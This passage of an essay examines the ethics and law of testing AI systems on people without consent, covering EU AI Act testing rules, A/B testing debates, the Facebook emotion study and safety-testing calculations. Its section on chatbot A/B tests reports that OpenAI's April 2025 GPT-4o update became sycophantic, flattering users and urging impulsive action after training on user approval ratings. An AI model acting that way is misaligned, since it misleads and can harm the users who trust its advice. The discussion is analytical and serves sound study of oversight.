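Subjects must normally consent, and Article 61 of the EU AI Act sets out what they must be told first, including the purpose of the test, any inconvenience, how long they will take part, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. They must also be told that they can refuse or leave at any time, without detriment and without giving a reason. Someone who withdraws can have their personal data deleted, although work already done with it stands. For a benefit claimant to leave without detriment, the agency would have to go on handling the claim in the ordinary way, so it would need to keep its old procedure running alongside the new one.

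The developer must also ensure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. A wrong credit score is easy enough to correct, but a hiring decision is much harder to reverse once the employer has given the job to somebody else, and time already spent in detention cannot be undone.

Tests of AI systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the EU's database. People who consent to such a test must still receive its identification number, but they cannot use it to look up the test. Journalists and refugee organisations cannot see the entry either, so they will struggle to notice if one agency tests the same group repeatedly.

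Article 60 requires appropriate protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it does not mention custody, poverty or immigration status. A healthy adult in a detention centre therefore has the same formal rights as a shopper trying out a new app, although he is far less able to use them.

As further safeguards, authorities can inspect tests without warning, and developers are liable for damage. Developers must report any serious incident, which can include a breach of fundamental-rights law. They must also reduce the danger at once, or else suspend or end the test.

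### When police may test without asking

Article 60(4)(i) of the EU AI Act allows testing without consent in law enforcement if seeking consent would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have "any negative effect on the subjects", and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so the exception can cover prisons as well as the police.

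The exception came from national governments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper from October of that year, shows that the exception was already in the position ministers adopted in December 2022. That version said a test must not have "a negative effect". The 2023 draft changed this to "any negative effect" and added a safeguard meant to win over the European Parliament, requiring the developer to include in the test plan a detailed analysis of why the test would not harm its subjects.

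The final Article 60 kept "any" and added the duty to delete data, but it does not require the analysis. The authority is supposed to protect people who do not know about the test, and without the analysis it may have only the developer's assurance that those people will not be harmed. The European Commission can specify what test plans must contain, so it could restore the requirement. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* gives the official reasons for the regime, starting with the wish to speed up development. It mentions the law-enforcement exception but gives no reason for it.

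### Whether "no negative effect" protects more than consent

In one respect, the exception protects people better than consent does. Article 60 does not forbid a test that leaves a consenting subject worse off, provided the output is reversible, but police who test a system on someone without asking may not harm him at all.

But he also loses every protection that depends on knowing about the test. He cannot withdraw, because withdrawing means revoking consent and he never gave any. He cannot dispute the developer's view that the test did him no harm, and once the developer has deleted his data there may be little left to check. Anyone who thinks secret testing is itself a wrong will say that it always has a negative effect, but then the exception could never apply. The drafters must therefore have meant some further harm, such as an arrest, a lost privilege or a longer investigation.

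Suppose a prison tests software that listens to inmates' phone calls for signs of a planned attack. Inmates will talk differently if they are asked for consent first, so the prison has a good argument that asking would prevent the test. The software then flags a call, and an officer who hears the recording thinks the warning is right. The caller may be punished if the prison acts on it, which is a negative effect of the test, but another inmate may be stabbed if the prison does nothing. The prison can avoid this choice by running a shadow test, either keeping the output from anyone who could act on it or using recordings so old that no threat remains.

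A live test could meet the condition only if the output could help people but never hurt them. Even a tool used only to move prisoners to lower security levels could fail if the open wing has few beds, because one man's early move may delay another's. Michigan's classification pilot could not use the exception, because it could place prisoners at a higher security level, which is a negative effect. If a European prison ran a similar pilot as a real-world test of a high-risk system, it would need the prisoners' consent and would have to let them withdraw from the test.

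Read literally, the exception permits careful shadow tests but almost no live ones. An authority could make it much wider by counting only harms beyond those the police would have caused anyway, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with the word "any".

### What the exception means for asylum seekers

The exception mentions law enforcement but not migration or asylum. The omission looks deliberate, since the rule on secret registration in the same article lists law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control separately. The definition of law enforcement does not mention migration either. An asylum agency that wants to test dialect-recognition software on interviews should therefore have to ask the applicants for consent.

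However, a border force may do both kinds of work. If officers test a tool while looking for smugglers or security threats, they can call the test law enforcement, even when most of the people they scan are asylum seekers. Whether they have to ask for consent would then depend on how they classify the test.

It is also unclear whether asylum seekers are better protected than prisoners tested in secret. Asylum seekers must have the chance to refuse, but they may doubt that it is safe to refuse the agency that will decide their claim. If they agree, they lose the guarantee those prisoners have that the test will not harm them. A more protective rule for captive people would both require consent and forbid any negative effect.

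### Supervised police testing

Kolain (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, argues that police should test AI under close supervision before they buy it or parliament authorises it. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled programme in which developers try out a system while public authorities supervise. Kolain begins with the case of Daniela Klette, an alleged left-wing terrorist who had been in hiding in Germany for decades. In late 2023, journalists found pictures of her by running a police mugshot through a commercial face-search program, which the police had no authority to use. After a later terrorist attack, the government pushed through a law that lets migration authorities compare asylum seekers' photographs with pictures online. Kolain doubts that they can do this without software that the AI Act bans.

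Kolain argues that data protection officials, independent experts and police could have found this out in a sandbox before the state spent money on a system that a court might later forbid. Testing also shows whether a tool that works in a laboratory fails on the street. These are good reasons to prefer early supervised tests to a hasty purchase. Kolain discloses an interest, having proposed sandboxes as an adviser in the parliamentary negotiations over the law.

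The proposal depends much less on waiving consent than it might seem to. Kolain's examples of real-world tests use volunteers, who might walk around a protected space to test software that recognises people by their gait, or hand over their own social media profiles. Police could also reuse data they already hold, but only under a specific law and only if the processing leads to no decision affecting the people concerned. Article 60(4)(i) makes an exception where seeking consent would prevent the test and the test has no negative effect. Kolain finds it unclear when both conditions would be met, and asks how police could obtain data from people who are not actively taking part. They might use old recordings or covert shadow tests, but both would need a basis in data protection law.

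### The 2026 amendments

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They came into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 60 previously covered only the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing. It now also covers high-risk AI in many regulated products, including medical devices and toys.

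Article 60a, a new provision of the EU AI Act, lets each member state permit tests of AI in a second group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. The state must first adopt its own testing framework, and the developer must agree a plan with the relevant authority. The consent rule and its law-enforcement exception still apply, but the requirement that outputs be reversible does not. That omission is understandable for cars, since a collision can't be reversed, but it removes a safeguard from the tests most likely to injure someone. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in a test, so it is unclear whether the consent rule covers a pedestrian who crosses in front of an experimental car.

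Articles 60 and 61 already apply. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) considers the most consequential change, but the testing articles still took effect on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the new testing provisions.

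Because of the postponement, a company or agency that puts a hiring or policing tool into ordinary service does not have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. If it runs the same tool as a real-world test, it needs a plan, an authority's explicit or tacit approval, and normally the subjects' consent. An organisation that wants to avoid asking for consent therefore has a reason to present an unproven system as a finished product. Data protection law and the Act's outright bans apply in both cases.

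## The view that testing on users is ordinary product practice

Defenders of industry practice think a company needs no more permission to compare two versions of a product than to release one of them. A bank can reword its chatbot's replies without asking customers, so on this view it can also reword them for half its customers and compare the results.

### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, so the groups start out alike apart from small random differences. If users could choose, enthusiasts would pick the new version and probably rate it well whatever its quality. The company logs what people do and calculates a metric for each group, such as the share who come back the next day. If the metrics differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. In an example from the textbook chapter *Introduction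 and Motivation*, Microsoft compared the usual display of adverts on its search engine, Bing, with one that gave them longer titles.

A test needs large groups to detect a small effect. A common rule of thumb puts the size of each group at 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the starting rate and d is the change to be detected. If 40% of a chatbot's users return the next day, a company needs about 154,000 people in each group to detect a rise to 40.5%. Few companies could recruit that many volunteers, but a large platform can reach that many users in an afternoon.

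Online tests are also cheap, so companies run them constantly. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer collected figures in her chapter for Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene's *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018). By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year. A Bing user was taking part in about 15 on any given day, and a Facebook user in about ten at a time.

### The A/B illusion

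The best argument for the practice is also Meyer's. Suppose an employer wonders whether its staff would save more for retirement if the yearly letter about the savings plan told them how much colleagues their age save. Hardly anyone would object if the employer sent everybody the old letter, or sent everybody the new one on a hunch. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) argues that nobody should then be outraged if the employer flips a coin for each employee to learn which letter works. Each employee gets a letter the employer was free to send anyway. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of finding the comparison more suspicious than an untested change for everyone.

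If the argument is right, the comparison is no worse for anyone than an untested change, and it is often better because the employer learns whether its hunch was wrong. An employer that tests a bad letter sends it to half the staff for one year, whereas without a test it might send the letter to all of them for a decade. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) recounts how the publisher Pearson Education added encouraging messages to its teaching software for some schools and not others. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. The press criticised the test, but without it Pearson might have given everyone the worse version.

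Meyer also answers the complaint that hidden tests treat people merely as a means. It seems to her that a company with reason to suspect its product is hurting users exploits them more by choosing not to find out than by running a low-risk test.

Meyer limits her argument, though, to low-risk tests that study how a practice affects the people who live with it, not an unrelated scientific question or a way to get more money out of them. The company must also have left out consent because asking would spoil the result, not because asking is inconvenient. When the law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract money from customers, Meyer replied that her argument already excluded such tests and did not let the researcher alone decide what counts as low risk. She favours outside review beforehand and telling subjects afterwards. These limits put her position closer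 to the case for waivers than to the idea that a product test needs nobody's permission.

### The Facebook study

Meyer developed the argument during a public dispute over a one-week experiment on Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people catch emotions from what they read online. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software hid some posts containing a positive word from one group, and some posts containing a negative word from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at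 random. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week.

Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in those posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words.

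Word counts are a rough guide to feelings, since someone whose friends seem subdued may write less cheerfully out of tact. The study is weak evidence that Facebook made anybody sad. It also can't rule out a larger effect on a few users who were already depressed, because it reports averages. Still, Facebook learned something about its product. Meyer explains that earlier studies had disagreed about whether friends' cheerful posts lower people's mood by inviting comparison or gloomy posts lower it by contagion, and this study's results point towards contagion.

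The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, a claim discussed in a later section. Two of the three authors were at Cornell University, whose ethics board did not review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained that the journal expects authors to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow it when it collected the data. Verma let the paper stand but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

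This made it clear who the rule applied to, but not whether the experiment was acceptable. The two sides were closer on that than the uproar suggested. Meyer defended the experiment, but she and several co-authors wrote in *Nature* that the researchers should have sought review voluntarily and told the subjects afterwards. She still found the outrage selective. In *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, published in Nautilus, she points out that nobody demanded a federal investigation of Facebook's launch, although it changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their wellbeing.

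### The line between research and product testing

The Common Rule does not cover most A/B tests because companies pay for them without federal money. Nearly all American universities require board review of all their research on people, whatever the funding, so a professor needs approval for a study that a company can run without it.

Most product tests would fall outside the federal rules on human-subjects research even if they were federally funded, because they aim only to improve one company's product, not to produce generalisable knowledge. Meyer observes in a handbook chapter that Facebook could have run the same experiment, written it up a little differently or not at all, and treated it as quality improvement. This would not have changed what users experienced.

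Meyer concludes that imposing the Common Rule on companies would mostly lead them to stop sharing their findings. That would be a loss, but it is also a reason to distrust the rule's definition of research. A hidden change to a feed affects the reader the same way whether or not anyone hopes to publish a paper about it. Meyer reports that Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the Belmont Report, similarly argued that the distinction between research and ordinary practice has led people to overprotect research subjects and underprotect patients.

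The law professor James Grimmelmann wanted instead to hold companies to the standards that universities follow. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, warns of "IRB laundering", in which a university hands enough of a study to an unregulated company to avoid both review and consent. Grimmelmann (2014), in *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering*, would let companies keep experimenting as long as they get informed consent and ethics review, which he says the law already requires.

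According to the Maryland Attorney General, a 2002 state law known as House Bill 917 applies the federal rules on human-subjects research to all such research in Maryland, regardless of funding, and lets the attorney general go to court to stop unlawful studies. In 2014 Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the attorney general, Doug Gansler, accusing Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of "blatant violation of Maryland law", according to MediaPost. OkCupid had briefly told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted otherwise. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that Gansler promised to review the allegations, and University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?* notes that both companies denied wrongdoing.

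The Maryland statute, as reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements*, drops the funding condition but keeps the federal definition of "research." A test meant purely to improve a product therefore seems to fall outside the law in Maryland as well. Grimmelmann's claim was strongest against the Facebook study, which had appeared in a scientific journal and which one of Facebook's lawyers repeatedly called research. Facebook maintained that the law does not apply to companies studying how to improve their services, according to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal*. Techdirt thought Grimmelmann's reading was a stretch.

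In 2019, Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer first introduced the DETOUR Act, which would have required large platforms to get informed consent before sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. It did not pass. Meyer's argument counts against such a law, because a platform could avoid asking for consent by making the same change for everyone at once. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, objects more broadly to across-the-board limits on digital tools, arguing that they burden honest firms and that existing law already forbids online deception but lacks enforcement. Better enforcement might deal with misleading match scores, but it would do little about a secret test of two honest versions, which may not deceive anybody.

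### Whether people dislike experiments

If the A/B illusion is common, people who accept two policies separately should often reject a test of one against the other. Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections. One group read that the director has a safety checklist printed on doctors' badges, another that the director has it put on a poster, and a third that the director randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did. The researchers also found the effect, though usually a weaker one, in six of seven other scenarios, including the design of self-driving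 cars, but not in the one about basic income.

People's reasons were not very consistent. In the four experiments where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of participants who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy made that complaint, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn concluded instead, in *Critical Condition*, that people don't dislike a corporate experiment more than its worst condition. If so, people who were angry at Facebook objected to its hiding their friends' happy posts, and would have been at least as angry if it had hidden such posts from every user.

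The two findings may be easier to reconcile than they look, because a test gives both the people who dislike version A and the people who dislike version B something to object to. In Meyer and colleagues' scenario about self-driving cars, 11.5% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the test. If the objectors to each policy are mostly different people, about 30% of participants dislike at least one of them, which would explain the result without any special dislike of experiments. Adding the two groups of objectors together accounts for the objections to the test, or very nearly does, in all seven scenarios of that study. It does not do so in a study of two blood pressure drugs called simply A and B. Participants had no reason to prefer either drug, and more of them objected to the test than their objections to the drugs could explain. Some of them do seem to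 have disliked the experiment itself.

The results may also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Mazar and colleagues reproduced experiment aversion when they repeated an original study, but after running six altered versions they concluded that the effect "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) question that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*. They note, for instance, that the altered versions had participants judge several hospitals and answer six questions about them, while the original asked only one question.

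A survey cannot show whether hidden tests are wrong, since people may object to harmless things or tolerate bad ones. But the results matter to an ethics board considering a waiver of consent, because it should ask whether the subjects would object. In the seven scenarios, between 17% and 37% of participants objected to the test, which is a large minority to overrule without asking.

### A/B tests of chatbots

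The examples in this debate are mostly letters, posters and news feeds, whereas a chatbot talks to people about their illnesses and marriages, and a new version can change its advice on all these subjects at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests as one of the company's checks on ChatGPT updates. After safety checks, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

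In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model did well on this check, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It followed the users' ratings and finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and afterwards described the launch as the wrong call.

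Defenders of product testing can fairly say that the launch did more damage than the test, since it reached everyone and not just a few users, and that a company that ran no tests would have done no better. But Meyer defends tests that measure how a product affects the people who use it, and this one mostly measured whether they liked it. An employer testing two letters about retirement can measure how much people save, which is the outcome that matters. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking their medication may give a thumbs-up to an answer that will hurt them.

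The way OpenAI trained the update made this worse. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

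Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned, in some cases, to let interested users opt in to an early "alpha" phase. People who opt in at least know they are trying something unfinished and can give its advice less weight.

### Where the argument fails

Meyer's argument assumes that the company could rightly give either version to everybody. If it would be wrong to give one version to all users, it is also wrong to give it to half of them. OkCupid could hardly defend misleading all its users about their compatibility, so it can't appeal to the A/B illusion to defend misleading some of them. It would need a different defence, perhaps that nobody knew whether its algorithm predicted attraction any better than the power of suggestion. Meyer accepts this limit. She says that if Facebook were skewing its feed to swing an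 election, it should stop rather than measure how well the skewing works.

The argument is also much weaker when the company already knows that one version is worse for users. Medical researchers traditionally run a randomised trial only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, and in her handbook chapter Meyer sees a similar problem when a company has good evidence against one version. In one of her examples, Gary Loveman, chief operating officer of the casino company Caesars, wanted to know whether gamblers would notice if slot machines kept 7% of their money instead of 5%, so he put both kinds on the casino floor. People played them equally often and lost more on the 7% machines. Caesars then set all its machines to 7%, and within a decade the change had earned it more than $300 million.

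Nobody needed an experiment to learn which machine was worse for the player. Meyer is right that if a 7% machine is acceptable, testing it doesn't make it unacceptable. But the players gained nothing from the test, so Caesars can't claim to have run it for their benefit. Its defence depends entirely on whether it may charge them more. A later section covers Meta's anti-abuse experiments, which were about protecting users.

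A/B tests can miss harm to vulnerable users because companies usually judge the results by averages. If a warmer chatbot pleased 99 users in 100 but fed the delusions of the hundredth, the average rating would go up and the company would release it. Meyer replies, fairly, that if users are vulnerable, people should worry about untested changes just as much as about tests. But a test protects that hundredth user only if the company looks for such harm and is ready to stop when it finds it. Companies can also use tests to find when people are most vulnerable, such as the time of day when a player is most likely to make an in-app purchase and regret it.

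Secrecy about the results undermines the argument too. Meyer thinks a company that tests people without consent, adds some risk and learns something important sometimes owes them the result, even if it changes nothing, so that they can decide whether to keep using the product. But she reports that many managers are reluctant to tell employees about an experiment even afterwards, because they fear outrage. Companies also have a reason not to publish, since publishing makes a test look more like research and so more likely to fall under the rules on consent and review. If a company finds that its chatbot leaves lonely people lonelier, keeps the more engaging version and says nothing, it has put its users at risk to learn something and left them no better able to protect themselves.

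The premise that an organization may change its system without asking is hardest to grant for prisoners and benefit claimants. A chatbot user who dislikes an update can switch to a competitor, which is partly why a company may change its product without asking, but a prisoner can't leave. If Michigan's prison department may rightly impose its new classification tool on every prisoner, then using it on a random half of prisoners and the old method on the rest would be no worse, and would show whether the tool reduces violence. But the department would first have to justify imposing an unproven tool on people who can't leave, and the fact that companies routinely redesign their apps doesn't justify it.

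## The argument that safety testing justifies exceptions

A company that suspects its product may hurt people can hardly defend a hidden test of it as ordinary product practice, since it would have no right to give everyone the dangerous version. Advocates of a safety exception think the suspicion is itself a reason to test. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The AI system may cause serious harm.
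2. A test on people would reveal the harm.
3. Asking those people for consent would spoil the test or prevent it.
4. The burden on them is small.
5. Testing without their consent is therefore permitted, or even required.

Researchers also reason this way about other online dangers. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether fake popularity leads programmers to download software. The researchers secretly altered popularity figures on live software platforms, in one case by inflating download counts on PyPI, a library of Python programs. They did not ask the platforms' users for consent because "full prior consent would destroy ecological validity", meaning that the experiment would no longer resemble real life. The University of Zurich team that secretly posted AI comments on Reddit gave a similar defence, which a later section examines.

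Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion needs a further principle about when a benefit to others allows a tester to proceed without consent. Gelinas, Wertheimer and Miller (2016), in *When and Why Is Research without Consent Permissible?*, offer one. If consent is impracticable, they would allow a study that infringes no right of its participants. They would also allow one that infringes a right in a minor way, provided its expected social value outweighs the infringement. A live safety test usually needs this second allowance, which anyone who holds the strict view of consent will reject.

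It is harder to show that such tests are required. A company may have a duty not to release an untested system, but it can meet that duty by not releasing the system. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* (Łuków, 2022) argues that people have an imperfect obligation to take part in research. An imperfect obligation leaves people free to choose when and how to meet it, so it would not entitle anyone to enrol them in a particular study. Łuków also bases the obligation on a social decision to make the resulting knowledge freely available to all, and a company that keeps its results private does not make them available in this way.

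### What a live test can reveal

To justify a particular test, a tester needs some reason to think that a specific system might cause a specific harm. The fact that AI systems can do serious harm is too general. The argument for an exception is also stronger when the tester did not create the danger, as when fraudsters already use chatbots to deceive people and a platform wants to know which warnings work. If the danger comes from a system that a developer has built but not released, the developer can avoid it by delaying the release.

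Live tests reveal things that laboratory tests miss. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Google self-driving car that came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which nobody would have thought to put in a simulation. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) discusses Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went through user studies and stress tests before Microsoft put it on Twitter in 2016. Live use revealed a weakness that those tests had missed, but only after users exploited it and the public was exposed to offensive words and images. Microsoft withdrew the bot within 24 hours.

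A test can also mislead its designers. OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o update in A/B tests than to its expert testers' doubts, so the tests may have made the harmful release more likely.

Results may not carry over to people who were not in the test, either. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 130 FDA-approved medical AI devices, 93 of which were not evaluated at more than one site. Those 93 included 54 high-risk devices. A program that reads scans well in one city hospital may do worse on patients elsewhere.

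### Whether asking would spoil the test

*Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* (Rebers, Aaronson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 115 papers and found three main kinds of reason for waiving consent: poorer data, practical problems, and distress or confusion for participants. Asking for consent can damage data in several ways. People may change their behaviour because they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). If a study compares informed patients with uninformed ones, the consent form informs both groups. In a trial that supplied heroin to addicted people, many in the control group dropped out.

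The Hawthorne effect is a serious problem for some AI tests. A user who knows that a chatbot may try to manipulate them will be on guard, so a test with full disclosure would be a poor measure of how easily it manipulates people who suspect nothing. But the effect hardly matters when the test measures the system's judgement and not the subject's behaviour. A benefit claimant who learns about a test after filing an application cannot change how a fraud model assesses it. In such cases, the tester's only objection to asking for consent is that some claimants would refuse, which would bias the sample.

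Several of the papers that Rebers and colleagues reviewed also mention faster recruitment, less paperwork and lower costs. These are reasons of convenience, which are not sufficient under American guidance on waivers. A stricter proposal in the review would suit safety tests well. Under it, researchers should give compelling evidence that the results would be impossible to interpret without the waiver and that no other study design would solve the problem.

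Guidance for AI evaluators generally assumes that they can ask participants for consent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats ethics review and informed consent as foundations of a valid trial. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) repeats advice from the US standards agency NIST to get informed consent from people who provide data for testing. For *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, the British government recruited participants who gave written consent and earned at least £12 an hour. A later section discusses how far studies with consent can replace hidden ones.

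### How small the burden is

The claim that the system is dangerous makes it harder to claim that the burden is small. If a chatbot is dangerous enough to justify a secret test, the people who talk to it during the test face some of the same danger. Defenders can reply that a test is short, involves few people and can stop at the first sign of trouble. This reply is good when the harm builds up slowly or the tester can reverse it, but poor when a single bad answer could lead someone to stop taking a medicine they need.

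Researchers who accept studies without consent tend to allow only low risk. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) discusses experiments in which bots act as ordinary members of an online community. It accepts that many of these experiments are possible only without consent, and concludes that they are therefore acceptable only if they clearly pose minimal risk. The computer networking conference SIGCOMM took a similar position in 2015, when it published a version of *Encore* (2014). Encore measures web censorship by having people's browsers request pages that their government may block, and a user in a repressive country might have trouble explaining such a request. The researchers had consulted their ethics boards, which raised no objection, but the conference's programme committee attached a statement that researchers should not expose users to "an appreciable risk of substantial harm"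 without informed consent.

### A break-even calculation

Defenders can answer that even an appreciable risk may be worth taking if the test prevents much more harm than it causes. Gupta and colleagues put this kind of comparison into a formula. For each possible test *a*,

utility(*a*) = E[information gain] − Σ *wⱼ* E[*harmⱼ*] − E[cost],

where E means the expected value, each *harmⱼ* is a different kind of harm, such as lost privacy or unfair treatment, and *wⱼ* is the weight that the team or a regulator gives it. The team should choose the test with the highest utility.

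A simpler version counts only injuries. Suppose a test exposes 10,000 users to a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, so it would harm about 10 of them, and a flawed release would harm 500 people. If the test has a probability *p* of stopping that release, it prevents 500*p* harms on average. It breaks even when 500*p* = 10, or *p* = 2%.

A 2% chance is harder to reach than it sounds because three things must all happen: the system must be flawed, the test must expose the flaw, and the company must then cancel the release. If the chances of these are 10%, 50% and 40%, the test prevents only as many harms on average as it causes. If the company is only 10% likely to cancel a launch it has already planned, the test prevents 2.5 harms on average and causes 10.

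The test is easier to justify on this calculation if only a flawed system can hurt anyone. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the test would then cause one expected harm instead of 10. It would prevent as much expected harm as it caused if it had a 2% chance of catching an existing flaw and stopping the release. Many live tests could probably meet that standard.

The comparison also assumes that the only alternative to the test is an untested release. If the company could fix the system or shelve it, the 500 harms would not occur even without the test, so preventing them could not count in its favor. The company would have to weigh the test's harms against the benefits that users would lose by waiting.

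#### Who bears the harm

The total expected harm of a test does not show who gets hurt. Gupta and colleagues point out that two tests can have the same total but distribute the harm very differently.

One way to justify the risk to each person is to show that taking it was in that person's interest beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) examines a version of this idea from the philosopher Johann Frick. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second, even though about a thousand children would die, because it is the better bet for every child and the doctors could tell each of them so.

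Suppose the product has 500,000 users, and a flawed release would give each of them a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm. If the company picks 10,000 test subjects at random, each user has a 1-in-50 chance of being selected and a 1-in-50,000 chance of being harmed by the test. If the test has a 10% chance of stopping the flawed release, it lowers each user's risk by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is five times the risk the test adds, so before the draw, every user has reason to want the test.

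The justification disappears if the company tests the product on 10,000 prisoners who will never use it, because they take all of the risk and get none of the benefit. It is also weaker for users once the company has drawn the test users. A selected user faces a 1-in-1,000 risk from the test, at most avoids an equal risk later, and would be better off if the company picked someone else.

Rüger rejects Frick's approach even for random risks. In one of his examples, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or disfigure 25 others, and someone must choose which. Rüger thinks it would be wrong to let the one hostage die, and just as wrong if the hostages were in opaque boxes and nobody knew which one would be shot. Not knowing who will die makes a small chance of death a better gamble for each hostage than a large chance of disfigurement, but it doesn't make the death easier to justify to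 the person who dies. A similar worry applies to a company testing a chatbot that it suspects will badly hurt users who have delusions, since the company can't make the test fair to them by declining to find out who they are.

#### Volunteers and the choice of figures

Even if a hidden test is better than no test, it may not be better than a test on volunteers. Suppose a flawed release would cause 500 harms. A hidden test with a 10% chance of stopping the release would prevent 50 of them on average. A test on 10,000 volunteers might be slightly biased and have a 9% chance, so it would prevent 45. The hidden test would then prevent five more harms, but the 10 people it hurts would never have agreed to the risk.

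Whoever runs the test usually also supplies the figures used to justify it. If the true risk to subjects is 1 in 100, the test can be expected to cause 100 harms, and it would need a 20% chance of stopping the release to be worthwhile, ten times the earlier figure. Gupta and colleagues warn that developers can slip into "wishful thinking", playing down immediate harm to test subjects in favour of vaguer benefits later. They contrast this with American nuclear regulators, who study the full range of possible outcomes and demand extra safety margins where they are uncertain. An AI tester could do the same by asking whether the test would still be worthwhile if its risk were ten times the best estimate.

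### Emergencies, epidemics and hospitals

Defenders often support the argument by comparing AI tests to medical studies that already go ahead without consent.

Goedicke and colleagues compare self-driving tests with emergency research, in which American rules let researchers enrol some unconscious patients under strict conditions. A passenger can agree to ride in an experimental car, but the company cannot ask every pedestrian the car might encounter. Goedicke and colleagues propose that approval by public authorities should partly replace individual consent, and that companies should have to share detailed data about crashes, near-crashes and moments when the automated system disengages. The authorities need the data to make an informed decision, and competitors can use it to avoid repeating dangerous tests. Sharing it would also bring some of the safety benefits sooner to the people who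 bore the risk.

Pedestrians resemble emergency patients in that nobody can ask for their consent in advance. But an emergency patient may die without treatment, and the trial must offer some prospect of helping, while a pedestrian gains nothing by crossing in front of a test car. The comparison is even weaker for chatbot users, because the company can easily contact them. According to Rebers and colleagues, papers on emergency research also say that researchers should respect any objection the patient expressed earlier. A company could follow this rule by giving users a standing option to opt out of all experiments, which would not reveal any particular test.

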